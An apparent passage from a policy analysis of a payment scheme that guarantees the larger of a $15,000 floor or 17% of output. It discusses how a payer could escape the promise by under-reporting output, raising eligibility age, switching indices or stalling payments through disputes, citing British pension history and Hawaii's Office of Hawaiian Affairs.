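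In a boom, the payer still has to disclose output accurately. If people receive the larger of $15,000 each and 17% of output, nobody needs an exact figure for output while it is below $30 trillion, because everyone receives the floor anyway. Above that, every dollar of output missing from the figures saves the payer 17 cents. If output were $300 trillion and the official figure were 5% too low, the payer would save $2.55 trillion a year, half the cost of the floor. The public would therefore have to audit reported output in good years and, in bad years, check any payer that said it couldn't afford the floor.

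A payer can also save money by reducing the number of claimants. Bell says Conservative governments "in practice paid for the Triple Lock" by raising the pension age. The OBR expects further increases, to 67, 68 and eventually 69, to save about 1% of output a year by the early 2070s. The IFS points out that poorer people lose most from a later pension because they tend to die younger. In the reference economy, removing 34 million claimants would cut the cost of the $15,000 floor by $510 billion. It would save nothing under a share of output, since the remaining claimants would divide the same total. The statute should therefore fix eligibility as firmly as the amount.

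Two promises also give the parties two things to dispute. In 2011 the British government switched to a generally lower measure of inflation, and in 2021 it decided that the earnings figures were too distorted to use. A payer can also drop one promise and truthfully say that it has kept the other. When Britain ended the earnings link in 1980, the law still protected pensioners against inflation, but the basic pension fell relative to earnings for nearly three decades.

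A dispute over the share could also delay the floor if both depend on the same calculation. In Hawaii, a conflict over airport revenue invalidated the whole law that defined the Office of Hawaiian Affairs' 20% share, and payments to the office stopped for a time. A drafter can prevent this by making the $15,000 floor due on a fixed date regardless of any dispute over the share, and by requiring the payer to add interest to any amount it later turns out to owe.
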